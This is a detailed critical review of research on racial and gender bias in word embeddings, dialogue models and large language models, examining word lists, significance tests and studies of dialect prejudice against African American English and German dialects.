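Language models split text into tokens. A string that occurs often in the text used to build a model's vocabulary tends to get its own token, while the model splits rarer strings into several tokens. Nayeem and Rafiei checked first names from Florida's voter register against the vocabularies of 12 language models. Among the more common names, 47.2% of those associated with white people were a single token in at least one vocabulary, compared with 17.6% of those associated with Black people. After controls for the name's frequency and length, the odds of being a single token were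 still 0.42 times as high for Black names as for white names.

This suggests that Black names appear in text less often than expected from the number of people who have them. Nayeem and Rafiei could not confirm this because they could not see how often each name occurred in the training text. Names such as "James" are also surnames and are common throughout the English-speaking world, so the number of American voters with a name is an imperfect basis for estimating how often it should appear in text.

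Unequal coverage would still make the text a cause of the racial result. But most people would take the claim that a model learned prejudice from human writing to mean that writers linked names like Latisha with unpleasant words, and a writer who never mentions anyone with such a name has not done that.

### How far the choice of words matters

The problem with frequency comes partly from the cosine. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* uses the fact that common words tend to have longer vectors. Suppose "door" has a dot product of 6 with each of two attribute words, so it is equally associated with both. If the vector for "door" has a length of 4 and the attribute vectors have lengths of 3 and 2, the cosines are 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5 and 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. WEAT would then measure a bias that isn't in the counts. A neutral word gets a score of zero only if the two attribute words are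 equally common. That is roughly true of many gender pairs, but it may not be true of pleasant and unpleasant words.

The same paper's example of contrived word lists compares "door" with "curtain". "Door" came out as more male when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". The paper reports p-values of zero for both results. With one target word in each group, however, there are only two ways to split the words, so a p-value that correctly counts the real split cannot be below 0.5.

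Researchers are unlikely to have deliberately selected the words in the career-family and racial tests, since the lists come from the studies on people, but the lists can still be unrepresentative. Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, took up an earlier argument by Antoniak and Mimno that such word lists can be biased and need checking before use. For example, most of the career-family gap disappeared when Sutton and colleagues used a longer list of names.

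*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* compares associations in the counts from Wikipedia with those in word2vec vectors to find how much training adds. It uses a measure that avoids the problem with the cosine. For 68 stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "housekeeper", the average strength of the gender association was 0.253 in the counts and 0.450 in the vectors. For 200 neutral words, it was 0.125 in the counts and 0.119 in the vectors.

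The association therefore came from the text, and training nearly doubled it, probably because "nurse" and "she" share many neighbouring words as well as occurring together. The doubling may be somewhat exaggerated because the 68 words came from earlier research on word vectors, which was more likely to pick words with strongly gendered vectors.

### Tracing stereotypes in language models

Results from word vectors may not apply to language models, which learn to predict text rather than to fit a table of counts. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between counts and stereotypes in two small models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, whose training text is public. They used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". For each pair, they calculated how strongly the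 subject, here "Italy", was associated with each adjective in a sample of the training text, and which sentence the model gave a higher probability.

The models tended to favour the stereotyped sentence more when the training text contained the stereotyped pairing more often, even after controls for word frequency and sentence length. This correlation was absent before training, was consistently significant from the 2,000th training step onwards, and held for most types of bias. Its timing and the frequency controls make the text a much more plausible cause, though the evidence is still correlational.

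Simple bias scores are weaker evidence, as Yahia and colleagues' own figures show. On one benchmark, Pythia preferred the stereotyped sentence in 57.8% of the gender pairs before training and 58.4% after. The first figure can only come from chance and the sentences' wording. For race, the share rose from 43.9% to 54.7%.

They also compared 25 models that other researchers had trained on different mixtures of text. One mixture had versions with and without Reddit, which allowed a rough test of whether online conversation causes the stereotypes. Leaving out Reddit changed the overall share of stereotyped choices from 56.2% to 56.3% on one benchmark and from 61.0% to 60.4% on the other. In a smaller model, changing only the random seed typically moved the scores by about one percentage point. The gender scores were slightly closer to 50% without Reddit, while the race scores moved in opposite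 directions on the two benchmarks. The model apparently learned much the same preferences from the rest of the text.

Counts in the training text do not explain everything a model does. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How far can bias go?*, found that a model exaggerated imbalances in its training data. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, report a change that the counts do not seem to explain at all. They asked successive versions of OLMo 3 to write stories about workers in 15 occupations, without stating the worker's gender. After the first stage of post-training, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.3 times as high as before. The examples in that stage contained only 7.7% more female than male words, and for most of the 15 occupations they mentioned men more often than women.

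Finding the particular passages behind a stereotype is harder still. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes computing influence functions as intractable at its scale, and instead retrieves training passages that resemble the model's output, which doesn't show that those passages caused it. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) does estimate influence, and traces a stereotyped answer from the model dolly-v2-3b to passages in its training text. But this is a single example, and the evidence would be stronger if the model no longer gave that answer when retrained without those passages.

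In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used retraining to check influence estimates for small language models. They found that the "influential" examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the grammar or fact in question. They did not test stereotypes. Different attribution methods may also point to different passages. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make, much as one can choose words for WEAT.

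### Career and family, and race

For the career-family association, the training text is very probably the main cause. A closely related gender stereotype weakened, disappeared or reversed when Brunet and colleagues removed particular articles, and stereotyped words already appear near gendered words in the raw counts. Word frequency is also a less convincing alternative explanation here. It would pull common words towards men, but "family", "home" and "children" are common too, so it would affect both sides of the comparison. The size of the association remains doubtful because it depends so much on sixteen first names.

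For race, the frequency of the names predicts the result that Caliskan and colleagues found, that rare Black names are closer to unpleasant words. Sutton and colleagues confirmed this result with longer lists of emotion words, but that doesn't rule out frequency as the cause, because the names are just as rare. Some of the association may well come from what people write about Black Americans, but the WEAT result can't show how much. A better test would count the pleasant and unpleasant words that people use around Black and white names.

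## Career and family words in dialogue models' replies

Liu and colleagues counted career and family words in the replies of their two Twitter models to test whether models link men with careers and women with family. They released their study, *Does Gender Matter?*, in October 2019 and published a revised version in December 2020.

### How the comparison works

The test messages came from a Twitter collection of about 2.4 million exchanges, separate from the one used to train the models. To build the parallel contexts, Liu and colleagues selected messages containing at least one word from a list of more than 120 gendered pairs, such as he–she, dad–mom and hero–heroine, and swapped each listed word for its counterpart. "My husband says he's tired" would become "My wife says she's tired".

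On any given measure, they call a model fair if

average score of replies to male messages = average score of replies to female messages

The score can be anything a program can compute from a reply. For the career-family association, it is the number of words in the reply that appear on a list of about 60 career words or about 80 family words.

Under the preprint's definition, a model was fair if the male average minus the female average fell below a small threshold. Taken literally, this would pass any model that used more family words about women, however many more, because the difference would be negative. The published version fixed that, but opposite biases can still cancel out. If a model mentioned careers more for men in messages about football and more for women in messages about hospitals, the two averages might be equal.

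The 300,000 pairs that each model answered are only a sample of the messages that people might send, so a small gap could be luck. Liu and colleagues therefore calculated a Z statistic:

Z = (male average − female average) ÷ √(male variance ÷ n + female variance ÷ n)

Here *n* is the number of pairs, and the variance measures how much the score differs from reply to reply. The denominator estimates how much the gap would typically change with a fresh sample of messages. A Z above about 2 or below about −2 gives a p-value below 0.05, and they then call the model unfair.

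The figures for offensive replies show how Z is calculated. An automatic classifier labelled as offensive 36.763% of the generative model's replies to male messages and 40.098% of those to female messages. The variance of a yes-or-no score is the share multiplied by one minus the share, which gives 0.2325 and 0.2402. These sum to 0.4727, so the denominator of Z is √(0.4727 ÷ 300,000), or 0.001255. Dividing the gap of −0.03335 by this gives the published Z of −26.6.

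The formula treats the two sets of replies as unrelated, although they answer matching messages. If matching messages tend to get similar replies, the formula overstates the uncertainty, which makes the test conservative.

### The results for the two Twitter models

These are the published counts, converted to words per 1,000 replies:

| | Male messages | Female messages | Z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
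| Generative model, family words | 21.6 | 35.1 | −18.8 | below 0.00001 |
| Generative model, career words | 3.4 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.21 |
| Retrieval model, family words | 137.8 | 146.6 | −8.0 | below 0.00001 |
| Retrieval model, career words | 9.5 | 8.4 | 4.2 | below 0.0001 |

The generative model used about 60% more family words when the message contained female words. Its gap in career words was also in the stereotyped direction, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. So there is good evidence that this model linked women with family, but little that it linked men with careers. The retrieval model showed both gaps. Longer replies to one kind of message can't explain both, because they would raise the counts of career and family words together.

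The gaps are small in absolute terms. In replies to female messages, the generative model produces about one extra family word per 74 replies, and the retrieval model about one per 114. In replies to male messages, the retrieval model produces about one extra career word per 900 replies. The very low p-values mostly reflect the sample size. With 3,000 pairs instead of 300,000 and the same averages, every Z would be a tenth as large and none of the four gaps would be significant.

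The family-word gaps have effect sizes of about 0.05 for the generative model and 0.02 for the retrieval model, well below the 0.2 that counts as small. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.72 found in people, because they are calculated from the spread across replies, most of which contain no family word. Effect sizes from word vectors aren't comparable with the human figure either.

The Z statistics also suggest that the generative model was probably repeating family words within its replies. If no reply had contained more than one family word, the absolute value of Z would have been above 30. The published −18.8 implies a much larger variance, as though a typical family word shared its reply with nearly two others. For the retrieval model, whose replies are real tweets, a typical family word shared its reply with about 0.4 others. Because a reply that contains "mom" three times adds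 three to the count, counting the replies that contain any family word would be a fairer measure.

Female messages also drew more offensive replies from the retrieval model (23.8% against 21.1%), and both models gave them more negative and fewer positive replies. All of these gaps were significant, but they concern tone and are not evidence about careers or family.

### A similar model a year later

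Several of the same researchers returned to the subject in a study of ways to remove gender bias. Before trying any remedy, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning*, tested an unmodified generative model of the same design. It had the same number of layers, the same layer size and the same learning rate, and it learned from the same Twitter collection. They trained a second copy on 500,000 exchanges from a film forum on Reddit. This time they used 30,000 pairs of messages from each site. These are again words per 1,000 replies:

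| | Male messages | Female messages | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, family words | 31.7 | 149.9 | below 0.00001 |
| Twitter, career words | 13.6 | 1.9 | below 0.00001 |
| Reddit, family words | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.045 |
| Reddit, career words | 202 | 138 | below 0.00001 |

On Twitter, the model used nearly five times as many family words for female messages as for male ones, compared with 1.6 times as many in the first study. For career words, the ratio in favour of men rose from a non-significant 1.1 to about 7.

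Neither study explains the change. The studies used different test messages, and training twice with the same recipe produces different models, as it does with word vectors. The models also differed in other ways. For example, the classifier labelled 17.5% of the second model's replies to male messages as offensive, less than half the rate for the first.

The p-values don't account for differences between training runs, because the Z test covers only variation among messages. A tiny p-value means that this particular model would very probably show a gap on another batch of similar messages. Another model with the same design and training text might show a gap of a different size, or none. The test can't rule this out because its sample is one model, however many messages that model answers. Training, say, ten models from different random starts would show how far their gaps agree.

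The difference between runs may be large because generative models of this kind often repeat the same few replies. Training favours words that are probable after a message, so the model often produces a bland sentence that partly fits thousands of messages. If the second Twitter model had a stock sentence with one family word in it, and gave it in reply to 12% of female messages and no male ones, that sentence would account for the whole gap of 118 words per 1,000 replies. After another training run, the stock sentence might not mention family.

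The Reddit model probably relied on stock replies even more. Liu and colleagues found that in its replies to a separate set of 8,289 messages, the number of distinct words was only 0.158% of the total number of words. If its replies averaged a dozen words, the model used about 160 different words in all of them combined.

The list of career words is so short that one or two of them probably account for most of the roughly 6,000 career words in the model's replies to male messages. "Office" is a likely candidate because people who discuss films write about the box office. If so, the count would mostly reflect talk about films rather than jobs.

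The family gap on Reddit is even weaker. The averages correspond to about 11 family words in 30,000 replies to male messages and 23 in 30,000 replies to female ones. If the replies to female messages had contained one fewer family word, the p-value would have been above 0.05.

Across the two studies' four models, all eight comparisons link women more with family words and men more with career words, although one result is far from statistically significant and another is barely significant. Three of the models learned from the same tweets, so their results aren't independent. Even so, the agreement is better evidence for the direction of the association than any of the p-values. The size of the association remains almost unknown.

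### Speaking about, to and as

The first study's test replaces "he" with "she" in a message, which changes the person the message is about but not the person who sends it. A woman who complains about her brother, for example, sends a message that the test counts as male. The test therefore doesn't support Liu and colleagues' claim that "dialogue systems talk to females more unfriendly than males".

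In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) distinguish between the gender of the person being spoken about, the person being spoken to, and the speaker. To see whether these affect language differently, they trained programs to tell masculine from feminine text on each of the three dimensions. They tested the programs on about 2,300 sentences that crowdworkers had rewritten to make gender clear on one of the dimensions.

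A program trained to identify the gender of the person being spoken about got 70% right on that task, but only 44%, worse than guessing, on the gender of the person being spoken to. A program trained to identify the speaker's gender got 78% right on that task, but only 47% on the gender of the person being spoken about. The first program also got 68% right on the speaker's gender, so Dinan and colleagues' conclusion that such programs cannot transfer from one dimension to another is slightly too strong, but the three dimensions are clearly not interchangeable.

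The distinction matters a good deal for offensive language. Dinan and colleagues applied a program trained on all three dimensions to a collection of dialogue that already had labels for offensive and inoffensive remarks. They counted only remarks that it classed as masculine or feminine:

| Share classed as masculine | Inoffensive remarks | Offensive remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Person spoken about | 81% | 71% |
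| Person spoken to | 45% | 60% |
| Speaker | 42% | 65% |

Offensive remarks were more likely than inoffensive ones to be about women and to be addressed to men. The program makes many mistakes, so the percentages are rough. Still, a model that learned both patterns could be ruder in conversations about women and when talking to men, and the swapped-word test would detect only the first of these.

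The models in the first study had little information they could use to treat male and female users differently. According to a description reproduced in *Chat corpus repository* by the GitHub user pliu19, the collection that supplied the tweets has messages on the odd lines and replies on the even ones. This format doesn't record the writer's gender, so a model could only infer it from the text.

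A few of the swapped pairs change the gender of the person spoken to. "Thank you, sir" and "Thank you, madam", for example, both address the model. Liu and colleagues do not report these messages separately. In the second study, they state that they are testing only the "about" dimension.

Smith and Williams (2021), in *Hi, my name is Martha*, tested how a dialogue model's language varies with who is taking part in the conversation. They had two copies of a model talk to each other, made one of them state its name, and compared conversations with different names.

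The gender of the person being discussed is the right dimension to examine for the career-family association, because the stereotype concerns what people associate with men and women. A model that talks more about weddings whenever someone mentions a woman reproduces the stereotype, whoever sent the message. This distinction between the person mentioned and the user undermines claims about how the models treated women who used them.

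### What the word lists count

Two accidents in the word lists push the results towards the stereotype, because replies often repeat a word from the message. "Manager" is on the list of career words, but "manageress", the word it is swapped with in the female version of a message, is not. A reply that repeats "manager" therefore counts as containing a career word, while a reply that repeats "manageress" doesn't. In the swapped pair "fiancé" and "fiancée" (the lists leave out the accents), only the female form is on the family list.

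The effect could be large enough to matter for career words. The retrieval model's gap of 1.1 per 1,000 replies comes to about 330 words in 300,000 replies, and people outside the project can't tell how many of those were "manager". Other family words, including "dad", "mom", "husband" and "wife", are also on both lists. Since both words in each pair are counted, they create a gap only if the model repeats one more often than the other. Recounting without any of the swapped words would show how much they contribute to the gaps.

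Some words on the lists are only loosely related to their topic. The family list, for example, includes "house", "date", "mate" and "guest". In the second study, a model replied to a message about a man who wished he could step onto a sports team's floor by saying he was "going to be a great guest". When the message used "she" instead, the reply said she was "a little jealous". Liu and colleagues use the pair to illustrate negative sentiment towards women, but by the published list, only the reply about the man contains a family word.

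The career list leaves out "job", "work" and "boss", which are probably the words people use most when they talk about work on Twitter. Their absence may help explain why the counts are so low.

Counting career and family words also treats all occupations alike. "She's a nurse" and "he's an engineer" each contain one career word, so a model that always assigned men and women to stereotyped occupations could show no gap. The count also ignores what a reply says. One of the biographies that Dinan and colleagues examined describes a film actress who put her career on hold because of her husband. That description would count as balanced because it contains a career word and a family word.

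How much the choice of words can matter is visible in the two versions of the first study. Offence and sentiment figures are the same in both, so the replies themselves evidently didn't change. The counts of career and family words did:

| Gap per 1,000 replies | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Generative model, extra family words for women | 19.1 | 13.5 |
| Generative model, extra career words for men | 0.6 | 0.4 |
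| Retrieval model, extra family words for women | 27.2 | 8.8 |
| Retrieval model, extra career words for men | 5.2 | 1.1 |

The most likely reason is that Liu and colleagues revised the word lists. The preprint's family list included "love", which the later list drops. "Love" is very common in tweets, and "I love her" may not be about family. After this and other changes, the retrieval model's family gap shrank by two-thirds. *Conceptualizing Social Harms Arising from Bias and Discrimination in Natural Language Processing* (Dacon, 2023), a dissertation by one of the original researchers, reprints the older counts.

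### Messages that the swap damages

Swapping gendered words is a fair test only if both versions are equally natural English. The list pairs "his" with "her" but has no pair for "him", although "her" can correspond to either. One test message in the second study, about a sick girl, ends by warning someone not to "get with her". The male version is about a sick boy and ends by warning someone not to "get with his". In the other direction, "he said I should call him" would become "she said I should call him", which is grammatical, but "him" now refers to someone else.

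Other swaps produce words that hardly anyone uses, such as "poetess", "huntress" and "millionairess". "God" becomes "goddess", so a tweet beginning "oh my god" would turn into "oh my goddess". Twitter models were trained on few examples of such words and may fall back on a stock reply. The retrieval model's replies to female messages were less varied than its replies to male ones, with a diversity score of 2.4 against 3.2, which would be expected if the female versions were harder to match. The gap could have other causes, though, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether it was significant.

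This could bias the career and family counts in either direction. Awkward female messages would hide part of the association if the model's stock replies rarely mention family, and would exaggerate it if they mention family often. Comparing messages that differ only in "he" and "she" would avoid most of these problems, since both words are common and the swap leaves the grammar intact.

### Where the generative model started

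Even a real gap in the generative model's replies may not come from Twitter conversation, because the model started with pretrained 300-dimensional GloVe word vectors.

The tweet-trained GloVe vectors that Pennington and colleagues distribute online have at most 200 numbers per word. The sets with 300 come from web pages, or from Wikipedia and news articles, so the starting vectors were very probably not from Twitter. Liu and colleagues do not name the set they used, but it may have been the web-crawl set in which Caliskan and colleagues found the career-family association.

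Training on tweets could then have strengthened, weakened or preserved any association that the web text had left in the ready-made word vectors. Liu and colleagues built their models with ParlAI, a software package for dialogue research. According to the documentation for ParlAI's *Seq2Seq Agent*, a researcher can let training update the vectors or keep them fixed, but Liu and colleagues do not report which setting they used. With fixed vectors, any such association would have stayed in the model's input throughout training.

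The retrieval model, which started with random vectors, is therefore better evidence of what models learn from conversation. It also had the smaller relative gap in family words, about 6% compared with about 60% for the generative model. This is consistent with the GloVe vectors contributing to the larger gap. But the models also produce replies differently, and the generative model tends to repeat itself, which could have inflated its figure. Retraining the generative model several times from random vectors would show how much of the association it can learn from tweets alone.

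## Pleasant and unpleasant words in replies, with dialect standing in for race

The racial half of the study by Liu and colleagues uses dialect in place of names or explicit mentions of race. To make the "black" version of a message, they replaced standard English words with words from a list of African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. For example, they changed "this" to "dis" and "friend" to "homie". They then gave each of their two Twitter models 300,000 of these parallel contexts and counted the pleasant and unpleasant words in the replies.

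These are the published counts, converted to words per 1,000 replies:

| | Standard English messages | Messages with AAE words | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model, pleasant words | 122.6 | 104.3 | 20.4 |
| Generative model, unpleasant words | 80.8 | 134.0 | −55.0 |
| Retrieval model, pleasant words | 284.3 | 233.8 | 35.3 |
| Retrieval model, unpleasant words | 123.1 | 171.0 | −42.1 |

All four gaps go in the expected direction, with p-values below 0.00001. The generative model used about three pleasant words for every two unpleasant ones after standard English messages, but more unpleasant words than pleasant ones after messages with AAE words.

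The gaps are also larger than those for career and family words. The generative model produced one extra unpleasant word per 19 replies, compared with one extra family word per 74. The gaps are still small by the usual convention, with effect sizes between about 0.05 and 0.14.

### What the swap changes

Liu and colleagues explain in a footnote that "white people" means people who use standard English and "black people" means people who use AAE. This treats a dialect as if it were a race. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) points out that not all Black people use AAE, and not everyone who uses it is Black.

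The IAT and the word-vector tests measured the pleasant-unpleasant association using names such as Latisha, which carry no dialect. A model could respond badly to "dis" without linking Latisha to unpleasant words, or the other way round. The counts in the table show how the Twitter models responded to dialect in writing, so they cannot show that the models learned the association that psychologists measured.

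In one respect, the dialect test is closer than the gender test to measuring how a model treats its users, because changing "this" to "dis" alters how the sender appears to write.

The list is a rough imitation of AAE, though. AAE has its own grammar, as De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) explain in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*. Speakers can leave out a form of "to be", as in "she fun", or use "be" for a habit, as in "he be walking to school". Only one of the roughly 90 pairs uses either construction. In that pair, "you playing", which drops "are", replaces "you joke a lot". Most entries are vocabulary or spelling, and many, such as "yup", "nah" and "sup", are slang that all sorts of Americans use. One pair is reversed, with "po po" listed as standard English and "police" as AAE.

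Swapping words one at a time also produces messages that nobody would write. The list replaces "a lot" with "dumb", so "thanks a lot" could become "thanks dumb". "Family" could become "blood", and "good morning" "dope morning". A model might well give an unfriendly reply to "thanks dumb", but the reason would have little to do with dialect.

Such accidents probably affect a minority of the messages, because "the" and "this" are on the list and are so common that many pairs must differ only in "da" or "dis". But that means a typical pair tests the response to one unusual spelling.

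### Words that appear on both lists

As with gender, some of the words that Liu and colleagues swapped in the messages were also among those they counted in the replies. A model that repeats part of a message could therefore show a gap regardless of what it had learned about AAE.

| Standard English → AAE list | What happens if the model repeats the word |
|---|---|
| friend → homie, family → blood, rich → balling | Only the standard version gains a pleasant word |
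| cool → sick, cool → ill, a lot → mad, I am sorry → my bad | Only the AAE version gains an unpleasant word |
| goodbye → peace | Only the AAE version gains a pleasant word |
| mad → tight, prison → pen | Only the standard version gains an unpleasant word |

Suppose someone writes that a friend is coming over, and the model replies, "Your friend is lucky." That reply contains two pleasant words, "friend" and "lucky." If the message says "homie" and the model replies, "Your homie is lucky," the reply contains only one. Similarly, "that's sick" is a compliment in the AAE version, but a model that agrees by repeating it has used an unpleasant word.

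The first two rows of the table make the models look more prejudiced, and the last two make them look less so. "Friend", "family" and "bad" are probably more common in tweets than "prison" or "peace" as a farewell, so the overall effect is likely to exaggerate the gap, though by an unknown amount. Echoes would have to supply one pleasant word per 20 replies to explain the retrieval model's whole gap in such words, which seems too many if most messages differ only in "the" or "this".

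If Liu and colleagues also swapped words in the opposite direction, which their description allows, "I feel sick" would become "I feel cool" in the standard version. The two messages would mean different things, and a kind reply that mentioned being sick would count against AAE.

### Informal replies and swear words

People tend to answer a casual message casually. A model trained on real exchanges would learn this, so it might use more slang and swear words after a message containing "homie" than after one containing "friend". The unpleasant list includes "shit", "damn", "ass" and "wtf", all of which friends use with each other. It also includes a form of a racial slur that some Black Americans use as a friendly term of address. A warm reply in AAE could therefore count as unpleasant.

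Liu and colleagues' example for race may illustrate this. A message complains about the music during a break. When it contained "this music", the retrieval model replied with a joke about a karaoke band. When it contained "dis music", the model picked a tweet, apparently about the rapper Future, that mentions the opioid painkiller Percocet and compares most of his songs to excrement. Liu and colleagues label this reply offensive, and it is crude, but it insults the songs. The more interesting change is in the topic, which went from karaoke to hip-hop because of one spelling. That change may itself be a stereotype, but counting unpleasant words would not identify it.

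Liu and colleagues also measured offence with an automatic classifier. It labelled 27.1% of the generative model's replies to AAE messages as offensive, compared with 26.1% for messages in standard English. For the retrieval model, the figures were 16.4% and 12.4%.

These figures may be skewed, because classifiers of this kind make more mistakes with AAE. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, cite two 2019 studies, by Sap and colleagues and by Davidson and colleagues, which found that hate-speech classifiers are more likely to flag text in AAE. Liu and colleagues ran their classifier only on the replies, but the retrieval model's replies were real tweets chosen to fit the message. For a message with AAE words, some of the best-fitting tweets were probably in AAE too, and the classifier could have flagged harmless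 ones.

The generative model's replies to AAE messages seem to have grown more hostile, but by less than the word count suggests. They contained 53 more unpleasant words per 1,000, but the classifier flagged only 10 more replies per 1,000. Many of the extra words were probably mild, such as "bad" or "wrong", or appeared in replies that the classifier would have flagged anyway. For the retrieval model, the increases were 48 for unpleasant words and 40 for flagged replies, so its replies apparently did become cruder, though not necessarily unkind.

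Liu and colleagues did not compare AAE with any other informal English, so their results could reflect prejudice against AAE, a general response to slang, or a lot of counting error.

### Judging the writer of a text

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, ran a much better test. They adapted a method in which linguists play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners to describe the speakers. Their material included 2,019 real tweets in AAE, each paired with a standard English version that means the same thing. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart begins "I am so happy".

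They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says [text] tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race. For each adjective, the comparison works like this:

association with AAE = average of log (probability after AAE text ÷ probability after standard text)

In an invented example where "lazy" always has a probability of 0.002 after the AAE version and 0.001 after the standard one, the result is log 2, or about 0.7. A positive result means the model links the adjective more with AAE.

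Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five language models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took their adjectives from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. In GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most strongly linked to African American English (AAE) included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The same three were among the five that people associated most strongly with African Americans in 1933 and 1951.

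Each of these adjectives is a stereotype in the sense used earlier, since it has content beyond good or bad. To measure something closer to an attitude, Hofmann and colleagues used ratings from −2 to 2 of how favourable each adjective is. The models' top adjectives for AAE were less favourable than those people chose in any of the studies, including the one from 1933.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' stereotypes about speakers of African American English (AAE) are more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans "ever experimentally recorded". The comparison is uneven, because the people in those studies described a racial group, while the models described the writer of a tweet in AAE. Asking people about the same tweets would be fairer, and their answers might be harsh too. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners judged a Black speaker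 who gave an alibi to be more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when the speaker used AAE.

Ranking the adjectives also doesn't show how strong the links are. "Lazy" could come first on the list for AAE and still be only slightly more probable after AAE than after standard English. The experiments on jobs and criminal trials give a better idea of how large the effect is.

The models linked African American English less with occupations overall. The links were weakest for occupations such as psychologist, professor and economist, and the strongest included cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. The strength of the link explained about 19% of the variation in the occupations' prestige.

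For the trials, Hofmann and colleagues gave the models a text by a defendant accused of an unspecified crime, with no other evidence. The models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In a second experiment, the defendant had committed murder and the options were a life sentence or a death sentence. The models favoured death in 27.7% of cases with AAE and 22.8% with standard English.

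A single tweet of this kind doesn't justify convicting anyone, so the 62.1% conviction rate for standard English shows how artificial the task is. The difference between the dialects is still informative, because nothing else in the prompt changed.

Hofmann and colleagues also tested an explanation that Liu and colleagues left open, that models respond negatively to any irregular English. They tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and found that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against errors could explain the results. Individual features of AAE, including habitual "be" and the future marker "finna", produced negative stereotypes on their own, and texts with more of these features produced stronger ones.

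### When the prompt names African Americans

Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models about African Americans directly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant". When the same models were given text in AAE that didn't mention race, their strongest associations were all negative. Hofmann and colleagues call the stereotypes in the direct answers overt and those triggered by dialect covert.

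They suspected that training with human feedback had produced the difference, so they compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which had no such training. The favourability of the overt adjectives rose from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. The favourability of the covert adjectives went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference well within chance. Human feedback seems to have made the model's overt descriptions of African Americans more favourable without changing its associations with people who write in AAE. The comparison covers only one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways too.

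Larger models predicted text in African American English better than smaller models and showed less overt prejudice, but they showed more covert prejudice.

Hofmann and colleagues attribute the covert prejudice to web text, including parodies of African American English. They argue that developers filter out open racism and train against it, but do nothing comparable for dialect. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining a model without such text.

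### Newer models still judge AAE harshly

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 newer models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Törnberg wrote 15 short introductions and 20 messages, each in both standard English and AAE, and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them.

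| Judgement | Change in "yes" answers for AAE, in percentage points | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Expresses anger | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The two largest changes are the hardest to interpret. Schools and employers treat standard English as the professional variety, so many people would also call a message in AAE unprofessional. A model that does the same has learned a real convention, which may itself be unfair. The changes in anger and toxicity are closer to the pleasant-unpleasant association, and convention is a weaker justification for them because both versions express the same content. These changes are much smaller, and the change in anger was statistically significant for only 9 of the 19 models.

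Törnberg built the AAE versions by applying known features of the dialect to his own sentences. Hofmann and colleagues found stronger stereotypes in texts with more of these features, so the gaps may be exaggerated if his versions contain more of them than people normally use.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using real tweets, in the same 2,019 pairs as Hofmann and colleagues. Three models (Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model) rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When they rated one tweet at a time, they gave standard English higher scores on positive traits and lower scores on negative ones, but most of the differences were small or moderate. Effect sizes were between about 0.59 and 0.69 for articulation, but below 0.2 for determination, which has little to do with spelling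 or grammar.

The gaps grew when the models saw both versions together. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes increased by 52% on average. This matters for uses such as ranking job applicants, where a model compares people directly. But showing a model two tweets that differ only in dialect also highlights the dialect and prompts the model to find a difference, so the larger gaps are partly a result of how the question was posed.

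*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* also supports the distinction between dialect and race. When Törnberg gave the models names instead of dialect, the models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names, the opposite of the result for AAE. A developer who checked only names would have missed the penalty for AAE.

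The negative judgements of AAE writers are the best supported of Hofmann and colleagues' findings. The hiring result has support from a different task, but neither Törnberg nor Kondapally and colleagues repeated the criminal trial experiments. GPT-4's greater tendency to convict AAE speakers or sentence them to death is therefore not evidence about current models.

### German dialects and Dutch street language

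Research on other languages helps separate prejudice against a dialect from prejudice against a race. Bui and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on seven German dialects such as Bavarian and Alemannic. They took 350 Wikipedia passages in dialect, made standard German versions, and asked the models to assign adjectives to the writers (a version of the LLM Word Association Test). On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for linking dialect with being uneducated, meaning it made the stereotyped choice every time. It scored 0.91 when it had to recommend jobs with different educational requirements.

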